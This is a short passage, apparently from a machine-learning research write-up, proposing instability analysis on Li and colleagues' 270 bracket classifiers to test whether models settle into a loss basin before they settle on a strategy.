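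The bracket classifiers would be a good place to start. For each combination of settings, Li and colleagues used five sets of starting weights and three data orders, so their 270 models include groups of three that began identically and differed only in the order of the examples. Measuring barriers within those groups would be instability analysis at step 0, and a diagnostic set for the models already exists. The models are tiny, so repeating the analysis with copies split at later steps would take little compute. If barriers between copies disappeared at one split step and differences in their rule disappeared only at a much later one, then settling on a basin and settling on a strategy would be separate events.
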